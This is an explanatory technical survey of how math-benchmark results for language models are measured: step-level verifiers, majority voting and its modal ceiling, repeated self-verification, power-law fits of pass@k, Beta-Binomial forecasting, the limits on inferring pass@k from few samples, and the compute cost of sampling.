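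The verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. If one of the ten drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.17, so a single bad step can push a solution down the ranking.

Paying people to read solutions is expensive, so the researchers mostly showed their labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but scored highly with the current verifier. The verifier must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment with automatic labels, random selection needed about 2.6 times as much data as this strategy to reach the same accuracy.

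The final test used 1,860 samples per problem from a model based on GPT-4, on 500 MATH test problems that the researchers had kept out of the training data. Later papers call this set MATH500.

| Method | Solved, best of 1,860 |
|---|---|
| Step-level verifier | 78.2% |
| Verifier trained on final answers | 72.4% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% |

The step-level verifier did better at every number of samples, and its lead grew as the number increased. The comparison is not entirely fair to the final-answer verifier, because the two trained on different solutions, and the final-answer verifier had about ten times as many. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using step-level labels from their large step-level verifier instead of from people. Training on step-level labels still gave better results. On 234 problems from recent science and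 mathematics exams, with 100 samples each, the step-level verifier chose a correct answer for 72.9%, the final-answer verifier for 63.8% and the majority vote for 61.3%. An earlier comparison on grade school mathematics had found the two kinds of training about equally good, so the advantage may depend on how hard the problems are.

Later work replaced the human labels. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common method that cuts a solution off after a given step, samples many continuations from there and records the share that reach the right answer. This share estimates p for a model that has already written those steps, so a step that lowers it sharply probably contains a mistake. The method needs only an answer key, but it takes many extra samples per step.

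*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that step-level verifiers typically fail to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and that critic models, language models that write a criticism of each step, did better.

*LeanPRM* (October 2026) trains step-level verifiers for written proofs, which may have no final answer to compare. It bases the step labels on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. For a faulty proof, the verifier's training reward is the share of good steps it labels correct multiplied by the share of bad steps it labels incorrect. If a ten-step proof has one mistake, a verifier that finds it and accepts eight of the nine good steps gets 0.89, and one that approves every step gets 0. The paper still uses PRM800K, as training data for a rival verifier.

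### Pass@1, a verifier and pass@32 for one small model

Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) reported all three kinds of score for a model with 1.3 billion parameters in *TinyGSM*. They had GPT-3.5, a larger OpenAI model, write 12.3 million problems in the style of GSM8K with solutions as short Python programs, and trained the small model on them. It solved 68.2% of the GSM8K test problems with one answer. A verifier of the same size, choosing among 48 samples, raised this to 81.5%, above GPT-3.5's 77.4%. The small model's pass@32 was 94%.

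The 94% comes from an earlier, weaker version of the small model, so the final version's pass@32 was probably higher. The verifier also had 48 samples to choose from, and pass@48 is at least as high as pass@32. The verifier therefore closed about half, or slightly less, of the gap in accuracy between a single answer and a perfect choice among the 48. Liu and colleagues label the 81.5% "pass@1" because the system submits one answer, although it generates 48.

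The researchers trained the verifier on the original GSM8K training problems, with 48 solutions to each. Mixing solutions from three stages of the generator's training, some worse than the final version's, raised accuracy from 78.9% to 81.5%. This fits the earlier finding that a verifier learns best from varied solutions. Majority voting helped little with these models.

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K with finetuning alone. Two years later, a generator and a verifier with 1.3 billion parameters each were enough, though they used far more training data.

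The two papers report opposite results on whether the generator or the verifier should be larger. Cobbe and colleagues did much better with a large generator and a small verifier than with the reverse, and concluded that the verifier might be relying on fairly rough cues. Liu and colleagues got 76.1% from a generator with 125 million parameters and a verifier with 1.3 billion, and only 71.7% with the sizes reversed. One likely reason is that, after training on the 12.3 million problems, their smallest generator solved 63.1% with a single answer, only five points below the largest.

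### Coverage of 98% and a selected accuracy of 41%

The gap is much wider on harder problems and with many more samples. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 MATH problems. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples per problem to 98.44% (126 of 128 problems) with 10,000.

They then tried three ways to pick the right answers without the answer key: a majority vote, the single sample scored highest by a reward model (a model trained to rate the quality of answers), and a vote weighted by each sample's reward score. Over the same range of sample sizes, the largest improvement by any method was from 40.50% to 41.41%. That is about one more problem out of 128, while coverage rose by about 20 problems.

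The 41% figure depends on the selection methods. The reward model was an existing one that ranked well on a public leaderboard for reasoning. The researchers did not train it on Llama's own solutions, whereas Cobbe and colleagues had trained their verifier on solutions from the model it would judge. A better verifier would have had well-reasoned solutions to choose from, because when people read a sample of the same model's correct GSM8K solutions, they found sound reasoning in more than 90%.

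### Why extra samples do not rescue a vote

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 5% of the time and one wrong answer 30% of the time. The other 65% is spread evenly over thirteen other wrong answers. A batch of 32 contains on average 1.6 votes for the right answer and 9.6 for the most common wrong one. The table shows how the results change as the batch grows, with ties counted as misses. The last column is an upper limit because it ignores the thirteen other wrong answers, which can also beat the right one.

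| Samples | Pass@k | Chance that the vote returns the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 8 | 34% | at most 4.4% |
| 32 | 81% | at most 0.2% |

As the number of samples grows, the vote becomes more likely to pick the model's most common answer. With enough samples, it almost always succeeds on problems where that answer is right, but it becomes more likely to fail where that answer is wrong, even though the extra samples also make a right answer more likely to appear among them.

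*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves the general rule. Add up the probabilities of all the solutions that end in the same answer, and a majority vote converges to the answer with the highest total. How fast it converges depends on the lead δ, the difference between the highest total and the second highest. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of random numbers, the chance that the runner-up draws level with or overtakes the favourite in n samples is at most

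e^(−nδ²/2)

With a lead of 0.25, as in the example, 96 samples bring this limit below 5%, while a lead of 0.05 requires about 2,400. The inequality is conservative, so a vote usually needs fewer samples than this, but a lead one fifth as large still requires roughly 25 times as many.

A wrong answer can be far more common among a model's samples than the correct one. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) drew 200 solutions from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model of 2024, to an AIME 2024 problem that asks how many triples of nonnegative integers satisfy two equations. One solution reached the correct answer, 601, and 124 gave the answer 1. On the 15 problems of that exam, a vote among 10,000 samples was no more accurate than a vote among 50.

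### The modal ceiling

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, use this to derive a limit on voting accuracy for a whole benchmark. The modal answer to a problem is the one the model gives most often. As the number of samples grows, the vote converges to the modal answer, so its accuracy converges to the share of problems on which that answer is right, which they call the modal ceiling. More samples don't raise this ceiling, and they make the vote worse on problems where the modal answer is wrong.

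They measured the ceiling in two sets of published samples. In Brown and colleagues' GSM8K data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved every problem at least once in 10,000 samples, but the vote levelled off at 87%. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the vote reached 97%. The other dataset, from Hugging Face, contains 256 samples per MATH500 problem from the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Coverage reached 88% and the vote 45%, with hardly any improvement after 64 samples.

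The 45% would be far lower if a vote required more than half of the samples to agree, because the small model gave the right answer more than half of the time on only 20% of the problems. On another 25% of the problems, the right answer won with less than half of the votes because the wrong votes were spread across different answers.

How soon a vote settles depends on how many answers compete for it. Bay and Yearick measure this with the effective number of answers, 1 / Σ p(a)², where p(a) is the probability of answer a. If a model gives ten answers equally often, the effective number is 10. In the example where the right answer has a 5% probability, it is 8 rather than 15, because one of the fifteen possible answers has a 30% probability. In the MATH500 samples, the median was about 13. They recommend stopping after a small multiple of this number, which here means a few dozen samples.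 They suggest raising the ceiling itself by changing the mix of answers with varied prompts, other temperatures or several models, but had not yet tested this.

Majority voting can solve only the problems where the most common answer is correct. A verifier that ranks solutions by their content can return an answer that appears only once, so its limit depends on how well it ranks them.

### The correlation ceiling

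The other limit that Bay and Yearick describe has nothing to do with choosing an answer. It concerns how precisely repeated samples can measure a model's average accuracy. Let s be the average success rate over the benchmark and ρ (rho) the variance of p between problems divided by s(1 − s). Then n samples per problem are worth only

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent observations, and this number never exceeds 1/ρ. For problems A to D, ρ is 0.62, so even unlimited samples of each problem are worth 1.6 observations. In the data from Brown and colleagues, ρ lies between 0.41 and 0.61, and 10,000 samples of a problem are worth about two.

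This is another way to write the formula for the noise from having too few problems. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, s is 0.27 and ρ is 0.48. With 128 problems, the standard error of its average accuracy is 3.9 points with one sample per problem, 2.9 with eight and 2.7 with 10,000. As before, these figures apply when the 128 problems represent a larger pool.

The name "correlation ceiling" can mislead readers into thinking that the samples for one problem influence each other. Bay and Yearick checked this with five separate sessions of the Hugging Face data and found a correlation within problems of about 0.0007, which is practically zero. The large ρ arises because problems differ in difficulty, so two samples of the same problem tend to be both right or both wrong. The limit therefore does not stop pass@k from rising.

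### Spending more compute on verification

The experiments of Zhao and colleagues suggest that much of the gap between a vote and pass@k can be closed by checking each solution more thoroughly. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro both to write the solutions and to check them, without any extra training. The procedure has three stages:

1. The model writes 200 solutions to the problem.
2. It checks each solution 50 times. In each check it rewrites the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, looks for errors and gives a yes or no. The average of the 50 verdicts is the solution's score.
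3. If the three best solutions score within 5 points of each other and disagree on the answer, the model compares them in pairs, 100 times per pair, and returns the one that wins the most pairings.

The table compares the results with a vote over 200 samples and with pass@200. MATH here is the set of 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues held out, and LiveBench Math is a mix of 200 contest and synthetic problems.

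| Benchmark | Single answer | Vote, 200 samples | Verification, 200 samples | Pass@200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, exam II (15 problems) | 6.7% | 26.7% | 53.3% | 73.3% |
| MATH (500 problems) | 85.2% | 92.0% | 93.4% | 99.0% |
| LiveBench Math (200 problems) | 52.0% | 59.0% | 67.5% | 82.0% |

On the AIME problem with the answer 601, the single correct solution scored 0.98, and the answer 1, which had 124 votes, scored 0.36. Zhao and colleagues conclude that pass@k matters more than pass@1 for a system that searches over many samples, and that training that improves only pass@1 may harm such a system. The falling test@100 curve of 2021 is an early example.

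Repeated checks help because they average out random errors in the verdicts. Suppose a model wrongly approves a bad solution in 20% of checks. If it checks each of 200 bad solutions once, about 40 get a perfect score. If it checks each one 50 times, their scores cluster around 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and a good solution that usually passes stands out. Averaging does not help with a mistake that the model overlooks every time. Comparing solutions in pairs helps in such cases, because the place where two solutions diverge shows the model where to look. On MATH, choosing answers by the 50 checks alone solved 457 problems, three fewer than the vote, and adding the comparisons raised this to 467.

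Zhao and colleagues also found that verification became more accurate with more samples. Among problems with at least one right solution in the batch, the system returned a right answer more often as the batch grew. They explain that a bigger batch is more likely to contain a right solution that is also clearly written and easy to check. This seems to contradict the decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw after 400 samples, but the 2021 verifier was a small model that scored each solution once, and Zhao and colleagues stopped at 200 samples.

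Each figure in the table comes from a single run, because one AIME problem takes about 130 million output tokens if every solution gets all its checks. Verification solved only four more of the 15 AIME problems than the vote did, and seven more of the 500 MATH problems. Its gain on LiveBench Math, 17 problems out of 200, is stronger evidence. On that benchmark's 44 questions based on olympiad proofs, verification solved one fewer than the vote, which the researchers attribute to an unusual question format that their prompts did not suit.

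Good verification also depended on careful instructions. Zhao and colleagues simply asked other models of the time whether each solution in a set of hard cases was correct. GPT-4o recognised 31% of the wrong solutions, and o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, recognised 69%. When shown a right and a wrong solution side by side, GPT-4o picked the right one 43% of the time, which is worse than chance, and o1-preview did so 85% of the time.

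## From 2024: how pass@k grows with the number of samples

Pass@k limits the accuracy any vote or verifier can reach, so the value of extra samples depends first on how fast pass@k rises. Brown and colleagues measured pass@k up to k = 10,000, and much of the later work on the shape of the curve uses their data.

### Coverage curves up to 10,000 samples

They randomly picked 128 problems from each of the GSM8K and MATH test sets and drew 10,000 independent samples per problem at temperature 0.6. The prompt contained five worked examples, and solutions were limited to 512 tokens. On GSM8K they tested two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On MATH the models ranged from Pythia-70M, with 70 million parameters, to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with 70 billion. They calculated coverage at each k with the unbiased estimator from 2021.

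Coverage on MATH rose for every model. Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of the problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000.

### The fitted curve

Brown and colleagues found that a formula with two parameters describes most of the curves:

coverage ≈ exp(a · k^b)

They borrowed the form from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which used a similar one to relate the pass rate on coding problems to training compute. Both a and b are negative. At k = 1, k^b equals 1, so a alone sets Test@1, while b sets how quickly coverage approaches 100%.

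For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the fit gave a = −1.33 and b = −0.43. The fitted Test@8 is exp(−1.33 × 8^(−0.43)) ≈ exp(−1.33 × 0.409) ≈ exp(−0.544) ≈ 58%. The table compares the fitted curve with measured values from the same data. The values at k = 16 and k = 1,000 come from Singh and Singh, and the value at k = 1 is the average success rate of 0.27 that Bay and Yearick used.

| k | Fitted curve | Measured |
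|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 27% |
| 8 | 58.1% | |
| 16 | 66.8% | 66.9% |
| 32 | 74.1% | |
| 100 | 83.2% | 82.9% |
| 1,000 | 93.4% | 93.3% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 98.4% |

The largest gap in the table, at k = 10,000, is about one problem out of 128. The formula describes the curve well, but the fit used points from the whole range up to 10,000, so the close match doesn't show whether the rest of the curve could have been predicted from only 32 samples per problem.

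The next table gives the fitted parameters for several models and the scores that follow from them.

| Model and benchmark | a | b | Test@1 | Test@8 | Test@32 | Pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, MATH | −6.43 | −0.27 | 0.2% | 2.6% | 8.0% | 58.6% |
| Pythia-12B, MATH | −3.92 | −0.35 | 2.0% | 15.1% | 31.2% | 85.6% |
| Gemma-2B, MATH | −2.45 | −0.38 | 8.6% | 32.9% | 51.9% | 92.9% |
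| Llama-3-8B, MATH | −1.98 | −0.42 | 13.8% | 43.7% | 63.0% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | −1.33 | −0.43 | 26.4% | 58.1% | 74.1% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, MATH | −0.75 | −0.46 | 47.2% | 75.0% | 85.9% | 98.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | −0.27 | −0.87 | 76.3% | 95.7% | 98.7% | about 100% |

The average distance between the fitted and measured curves was 0.3 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH and about 2 points for Pythia-12B and Gemma-2B.

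With k on a logarithmic scale, the curves are S-shaped. Within one family of models, they have nearly the same shape and differ mainly in horizontal position. In the formula, the shape depends only on b, which sets the factor by which k must grow to raise coverage from one level to another. For all three Llama 3 models on MATH, going from 50% to 75% takes about seven or eight times as many samples: from 12 to 99 for Llama-3-8B, from 5 to 35 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 1 to 8 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

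Brown and colleagues describe pass@k for their Llama and Gemma models as growing nearly log-linearly, so each tenfold increase in k adds about the same number of points. This holds best in the middle of the S-shaped curve. With each tenfold increase in k from 1 to 10,000, the fitted curve for Pythia-12B gains 15, 28, 25 and 15 points, and the one for Llama-3-8B-Instruct gains 35, 22, 10 and 4. On FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark, growth in later runs was slower than logarithmic.

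The formula always approaches 100%, so it cannot account for a problem that no sample will ever solve. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on GSM8K, the problem with the wrong reference answer caps the true score at 127 out of 128, or 99.2%, and the fitted curve passes that cap after about a dozen samples. The formula also fits poorly on MiniF2F, a benchmark of proofs in Lean, where it missed by 3 points on average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The fitted a is again −1.33, but b is only −0.08, so the curve starts at the same 26% as on MATH and reaches 53% at k = 10,000.

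### Exponential for each problem, a power law for the average

Once coverage is high, the share of problems still unsolved, f, is small, and −log(1 − f) is close to f. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the unsolved share is therefore roughly 1.33 · k^(−0.43). This is a power law, so each halving of the unsolved share takes about five times as many samples.

For a single problem, by contrast, the chance of remaining unsolved is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. With p = 5%, every 14 extra samples halve it, however many the model has already drawn. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked how the average of such curves can fall so slowly. They plotted the Pythia results for each of the 128 MATH problems and confirmed that the individual curves fall exponentially while the average follows a power law.

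This is because p, the chance that a single sample is correct, varies widely between problems. If Pythia-160M had the same 0.27% chance on every MATH problem, 1,000 samples would leave 7% of them unsolved and 10,000 would leave almost none. In the experiment, 43% were still unsolved after 10,000 samples.

After k samples, a problem with p = 1/k has about a 37% chance of being unsolved, and one with p = 5/k has less than a 1% chance. The unsolved problems are therefore mostly those with p below about 1/k, and the average failure rate depends on how many such problems the benchmark has. If it has many problems at every scale of p, for example near 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, each new batch of samples solves the rest of one group and almost none of the next.

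### From the density of p to the power law

Let f(p) be the density of p over the benchmark, so that the share of problems with p between two nearby values is f(p) times the distance between them. Suppose that near zero the density has the form

f(p) ≈ C · p^(α−1)

for some positive constants C and α. The average failure rate at k is

failure(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

For large k, only small values of p contribute, and there (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Substituting u = kp gives

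failure(k) ≈ C ∫ p^(α−1) e^(−kp) dp = C · k^(−α) ∫ u^(α−1) e^(−u) du = C · Γ(α) · k^(−α)

where Γ(α), the gamma function, stands for the last integral and does not depend on k. The failure rate is thus proportional to k^(−α), and α corresponds to −b in the fitted formula. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: if the failure rate follows a power law with exponent α, the density must have this form near zero.

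An α of 1 means the density is flat near p = 0. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1), so Test@1 is 50%, Test@8 is 88.9% and Test@32 is 97.0%. An α below 1 means problems are concentrated near p = 0. If no problem has a p below some minimum, the failure rate does not follow a power law. With p spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, Test@1 is still 50%, but only 0.12% of problems remain unsolved at k = 32, compared with 3.0% when p is spread between 0 and 1.

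The theory can be checked by counting hard problems. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the fitted a and b imply that about 22 of the 128 problems have a p between 1/1,000 and 1/64, and Singh and Singh counted 23 in the 10,000-sample data. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the formula implies about 11, and they counted 8.

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the power law to a "small fraction" of tasks with extremely low success rates. That explanation fits the larger models, but Pythia-160M failed on more than 40% of the problems even at k = 10,000. The power law also can't continue indefinitely on a finite benchmark. Eventually only the hardest solvable problem is left, and the failure rate then falls exponentially with k, or stays flat if the remaining problems have wrong reference answers.

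Schaeffer and colleagues offer two guesses about why p has this spread. Benchmark designers may deliberately mix easy and hard problems, and researchers may be more likely to write about curves that follow a neat law.

### Larger models have steeper curves

Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the exponent separately for seven Pythia models on MATH. It rose steadily with size, from 0.194 at 70 million parameters to 0.315 at 1 billion and 0.370 at 12 billion. Taking ten times as many samples reduces −log(pass@k) to 64% of its previous value for the smallest model and to 43% for the largest. Larger models therefore start higher and also close the remaining gap faster as k grows.

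Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, offers a possible reason in a simplified setting where only a model's last, linear layer learns. Each example has its own level of noise, and an attempt succeeds if a noisy target lands close enough to the model's prediction. Success can be rare because the example is very noisy or because the prediction is far off, and more training data reduces the second cause. The power-law exponent in the formulas first grows with the amount of training data, then stops at a limit that depends only on how noisy the hardest examples are. Levi found similar behaviour in simulations and in a small experiment in which one model learned from another's GSM8K solutions. The Pythia results fit this explanation but do not directly test the effect of extra training, because the models differ in size and all trained on similar data.

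### Forecasting from a small batch

A team that can draw only 16 or 64 samples per problem may still want to know pass@1,000. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why extending a line fitted to the first part of the curve is unreliable.

One reason is that the estimates for different k come from the same samples. For a single problem, the estimate at one k determines the estimate at every other, so the 32 points on the curve are not independent. Some points are also much noisier than others, but ordinary regression gives them equal weight. For a problem with p = 1/16 and 32 samples, the standard error is 4 points for Test@1 and 33 points for Test@32.

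The curve may also have a different slope at small k than at large k. Suppose the failure rate is 0.6/k + 0.05/k^0.25. It is 65% at k = 1 and 6.25% at k = 16, and the first term is the larger one at both points. A straight line through these points on logarithmic axes predicts a failure rate of about 0.03% at k = 10,000. The true value is 0.5%, because the second term falls more slowly and by then makes up nearly all of the failure rate.

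In experiments by Kazdan and colleagues, regression often predicted pass rates above 100%. The regression they write down makes pass@k itself proportional to a power of k, which has no upper limit. Brown and colleagues' formula can never exceed 100%, so this result does not show how well it would forecast.

Schaeffer and colleagues had already proposed estimating the distribution of p and calculating the curve from it. Their method bins problems by observed success rate and fits a distribution to the bin counts. Kazdan and colleagues found that it gives too much weight to very small values of p, so it underpredicts pass@k at large k.

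Their own method works with the counts directly. It assumes that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. If a problem with success probability p gets b attempts, the number of successes s follows the binomial distribution, and averaging over all possible p gives the Beta-Binomial probability

P(s successes in b attempts) = C(b, s) · B(s + α, b − s + β) / B(α, β)

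where B is the beta function, a standard integral that any statistics package can calculate. The method picks the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. The forecast then follows from the average of (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution:

forecast pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

With α = 0.4 and β = 1, for example, Test@1 is 28.6%, Test@8 is 62.7%, Test@32 is 78.0% and pass@1,000 is 94.4%. This curve resembles that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH. Near zero, the density of this distribution is proportional to p^(α−1), so the failure rate at large k falls as k^(−α), as in the theory above. A problem with no successes can be handled directly because the formula gives the probability of that result for each possible α and β.

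The second part of the method decides which problems to sample. Whether p is 0.25 or 0.75 hardly matters at large k, because the model will almost certainly solve the problem either way. The next sample therefore goes to a problem with the fewest successes, and among those to one with the fewest attempts. Suppose half of 100 problems have p = 0.3 and the other half are impossible. An equal split of 10,000 samples gives each impossible problem 100 attempts. The adaptive rule stops sampling the solvable problems after their first success and gives each impossible one nearly 200 attempts, which makes it easier to tell impossible problems from very hard ones.

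Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on the 10,000-sample MATH data, with budgets from about 1 to about 78 samples per problem. Its forecasts of pass@k, for k between 10 and 1,000, had the smallest errors at almost every budget and k. They could not separate the effect of adaptive sampling from that of the Beta-Binomial fit on these data. They also ran a simulation with 64 problems, an average of four samples per problem, and p spread evenly between 0 and 1. At k = 1,000, the new method's typical error was 0.4 points with equal sampling and 0.2 with adaptive sampling, compared with 17 points for the older binning method with equal sampling. This simulation favours the new method because an even spread is itself a Beta distribution.

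Real values of p need not follow a Beta distribution. According to the paper, even with unlimited samples the forecast converges to the curve of the best-fitting Beta distribution, which may differ from the true curve. The paper also reports that success rates below one in 10,000 could not be checked, and that companies may need forecasts for k far beyond 10,000.

### Predicting the curve from the question alone

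A different approach estimates p for each question before the model writes an answer. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on a model's internal activations after it reads the question. The training target was the model's success rate over many samples. Running the probe takes less compute than generating one token. The researchers used the predicted p to simulate pass@k for every question in MATH500 and compared it with the measured value.

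The table gives the typical error per question, calculated as the square root of their mean squared error.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 19 points | 18 points | 15 points | 12 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 22 points | 20 points | 16 points | 12 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15 points | 10 points | 8 points | 5 points |

These are errors for individual questions, and some cancel out when averaged over a benchmark. Yang and colleagues compared the probe with a forecast that uses the outcome of one real sample as its estimate of p. If that sample is wrong, the estimate is zero, so the forecast is zero for every k even if the model would succeed half the time. At k = 64 this forecast was off by 21 to 39 points.

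The errors in the table probably fall because most MATH500 questions are easy enough for these models that pass@64 is close to 100%, so any moderately high estimate of p gives the right result. The drop is probably not evidence that the probe predicts hard questions better. Prediction becomes difficult again at larger k. Estimates of 2% and 0.02% differ little under an ordinary error measure, but the first implies a pass@1,000 of practically 100% and the second 18%.

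Prompting models to estimate their own chance of success also worked for some of them. On MATH500, gpt-oss-20b's estimates of p were slightly better than the probe's. On AIME problems, Qwen3-8B was so overconfident that its estimates were less accurate than random numbers.

### What n samples per problem cannot determine

Singh and Singh proved that, with no assumption about the distribution of p, n samples per problem determine pass@k for k up to n. They also proved that the samples generally don't determine it for any larger k, even with an unlimited number of problems.

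With one sample per problem (n = 1), we can estimate only the average p. If Test@1 is 50%, Test@8 could be 99.6% because every problem has p = 0.5, or it could be 50% because the model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest.

Taking more samples per problem makes the possible distributions harder to tell apart by eye, but it does not remove the ambiguity. Suppose that p, the chance that a sample solves a given problem, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 on one benchmark, while on another it is 0.211 for half of the problems and 0.789 for the other half. With three samples per problem, both benchmarks are expected to have a quarter of their problems with no correct answers, a quarter with one, a quarter with two and a quarter with three, so adding more problems would not help distinguish them. But at k = 32, the first benchmark has 3.0% of its problems unsolved and the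 second 0.025%, a difference of about 120 times.

The general proof uses the same idea. The chance of each count from 0 to n is the average of a degree-n polynomial in p, so knowing all these chances is the same as knowing the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n. The failure rate at k is the average of (1 − p)^k, which depends on the averages up to p^k. When k is greater than n, the averages beyond p^n are unknown, so the failure rate generally can't be determined. One exception is when two samples per problem show that the average of p² equals the square of the average of p. Every problem then has the same p, which determines the whole curve.

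To see how much this matters in practice, Singh and Singh reanalyzed the data from Brown and colleagues. They treated each problem's success rate over 10,000 samples as its true p, then calculated the distribution of success counts that an evaluation with 16 or 64 samples per problem would produce if it had unlimited problems of the same mix. Finally, they calculated the lowest and highest failure rates at k = 1,000 among all distributions of p that would produce the same counts.

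| Model and benchmark | Measured failure at k = 1,000 | Possible range from n = 16 | Possible range from n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, CodeContests | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

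With n = 16, the highest possible failure rate is 1.5 times the lowest on CodeContests (a programming benchmark) and 2.2 times on GSM8K. On MATH, it is 183 times the lowest for the smaller model and more than 2,600 times for the larger one. The last factor is large mainly because the lowest possible rate is almost zero. In terms of pass@1,000, the same range is 92.5% to just under 100%.

With n = 64 the ranges become narrow. On GSM8K the range is practically a single value, because one problem is far harder than all the others and 64 samples separate it cleanly from the rest. However, for a benchmark with p spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest possible failure rate with n = 64 is still 22% above the lowest. All these ranges also leave out the noise from having only 128 problems. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH with n = 16, a cautious 95% interval that includes this noise runs from practically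 zero to a failure rate of 42%.

The theorem applies to evaluations that pool the counts and treat the problems as draws from a larger set. On a fixed list of problems, each problem's count is evidence about its own p, so in principle the counts determine the pass@k curve. But 16 samples cannot distinguish a p of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, and the forecast for k = 1,000 depends on that difference.

### What forecasts can still offer

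Singh and Singh also tested the Beta-Binomial forecast on the same data, using 64 samples for every problem instead of adaptive sampling. They adjusted the success rates slightly to avoid treating an observed rate of zero as a true zero.

| Model and benchmark | Forecast failure at k = 1,000 | Adjusted measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 8.7% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, MATH | 4.3% | 3.0% |
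| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 0.001% | 0.21% |

On MATH the forecasts of pass@1,000 were too low by 2.2 and 1.3 points, which is accurate enough for many purposes. On GSM8K the forecast was off by only a fifth of a point, but the predicted failure rate was about 200 times too small, which would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know how many problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. A smooth curve with two parameters cannot represent 126 fairly easy problems and a single very hard one.

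Singh and Singh accept that forecasts from a power law or a Beta-Binomial model can be useful, especially if they correctly predict held-out results at a larger number of samples. Such a forecast is then supported by that success and by the assumed distribution of p, since the small batch alone cannot confirm the shape of the curve near zero. They recommend that papers report direct estimates only for k up to n, and beyond that give the range of possible values alongside any forecast. A team that draws 32 samples per problem can therefore report Test@1, Test@8 and Test@32 without a model of the curve, but needs one for any larger k.

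## From 2024: what extra samples cost in test-time compute

Drawing 32 samples takes more computation than drawing one, but not always 32 times as much. Two models with the same k can also use very different amounts. Researchers usually count the computation in FLOPs, which are individual additions or multiplications.

### From k to operations

Brown and colleagues estimate the cost of k samples from the size of the model and the number of tokens:

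operations per token ≈ 2 × (parameters + 2 × layers × width × context length)

total ≈ operations to read the prompt once + k × operations to write one answer

The model uses each parameter about once per token, in one multiplication and one addition, which gives the factor of 2. The rest of the bracket is the computation for attention to earlier tokens. Layers are the model's successive processing stages, width is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token, and context length is the number of tokens so far. For Llama-3-8B, with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, attention adds about 3% to the computation per token at a context length of 1,000 tokens and doubles it at about 30,000.

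The prompt counts once because the server can process it once and reuse the result for every sample. The table shows how many tokens a model processes in two invented cases.

| k | Prompt of 1,000 tokens, answers of 250 | Prompt of 200 tokens, answers of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | 10,200 |
| 8 | 3,000 (2.4 times as many) | 80,200 (7.9 times) |
| 32 | 9,000 (7.2 times) | 320,200 (31 times) |

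Drawing 32 samples takes little extra compute when the prompt is long and the answers are short. With long reasoning, compute grows almost in proportion to k, and a single answer takes more tokens than 32 short ones.

A verifier has to read every sample, so if reading a token takes as much compute as writing one, a verifier the same size as the generator roughly doubles the compute per sample. In the experiments of Tan and colleagues, a verifier with 8 billion parameters checked solutions from a model with 1 billion, so checking a solution took about eight times as much compute as writing it. Four checked samples therefore took about as much compute as 36 unchecked ones. On GSM8K, a majority vote over 32 unchecked samples reached 66.8%, while using the verifier to pick the best of four samples reached only 62.5%. Picking the best of 32 reached 71.8%, but took about nine times as much compute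 as the vote.

Brown and colleagues call operation counts a crude measure of cost. A chip can read many tokens at once but writes each answer one token at a time, and a server can use its hardware more fully when it draws many samples from one prompt than when it answers separate chat requests. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) makes the related criticism that research on test-time methods generally looks for the best use of compute and neglects the performance of the whole system.

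### Nine samples from a small model or one from a large one

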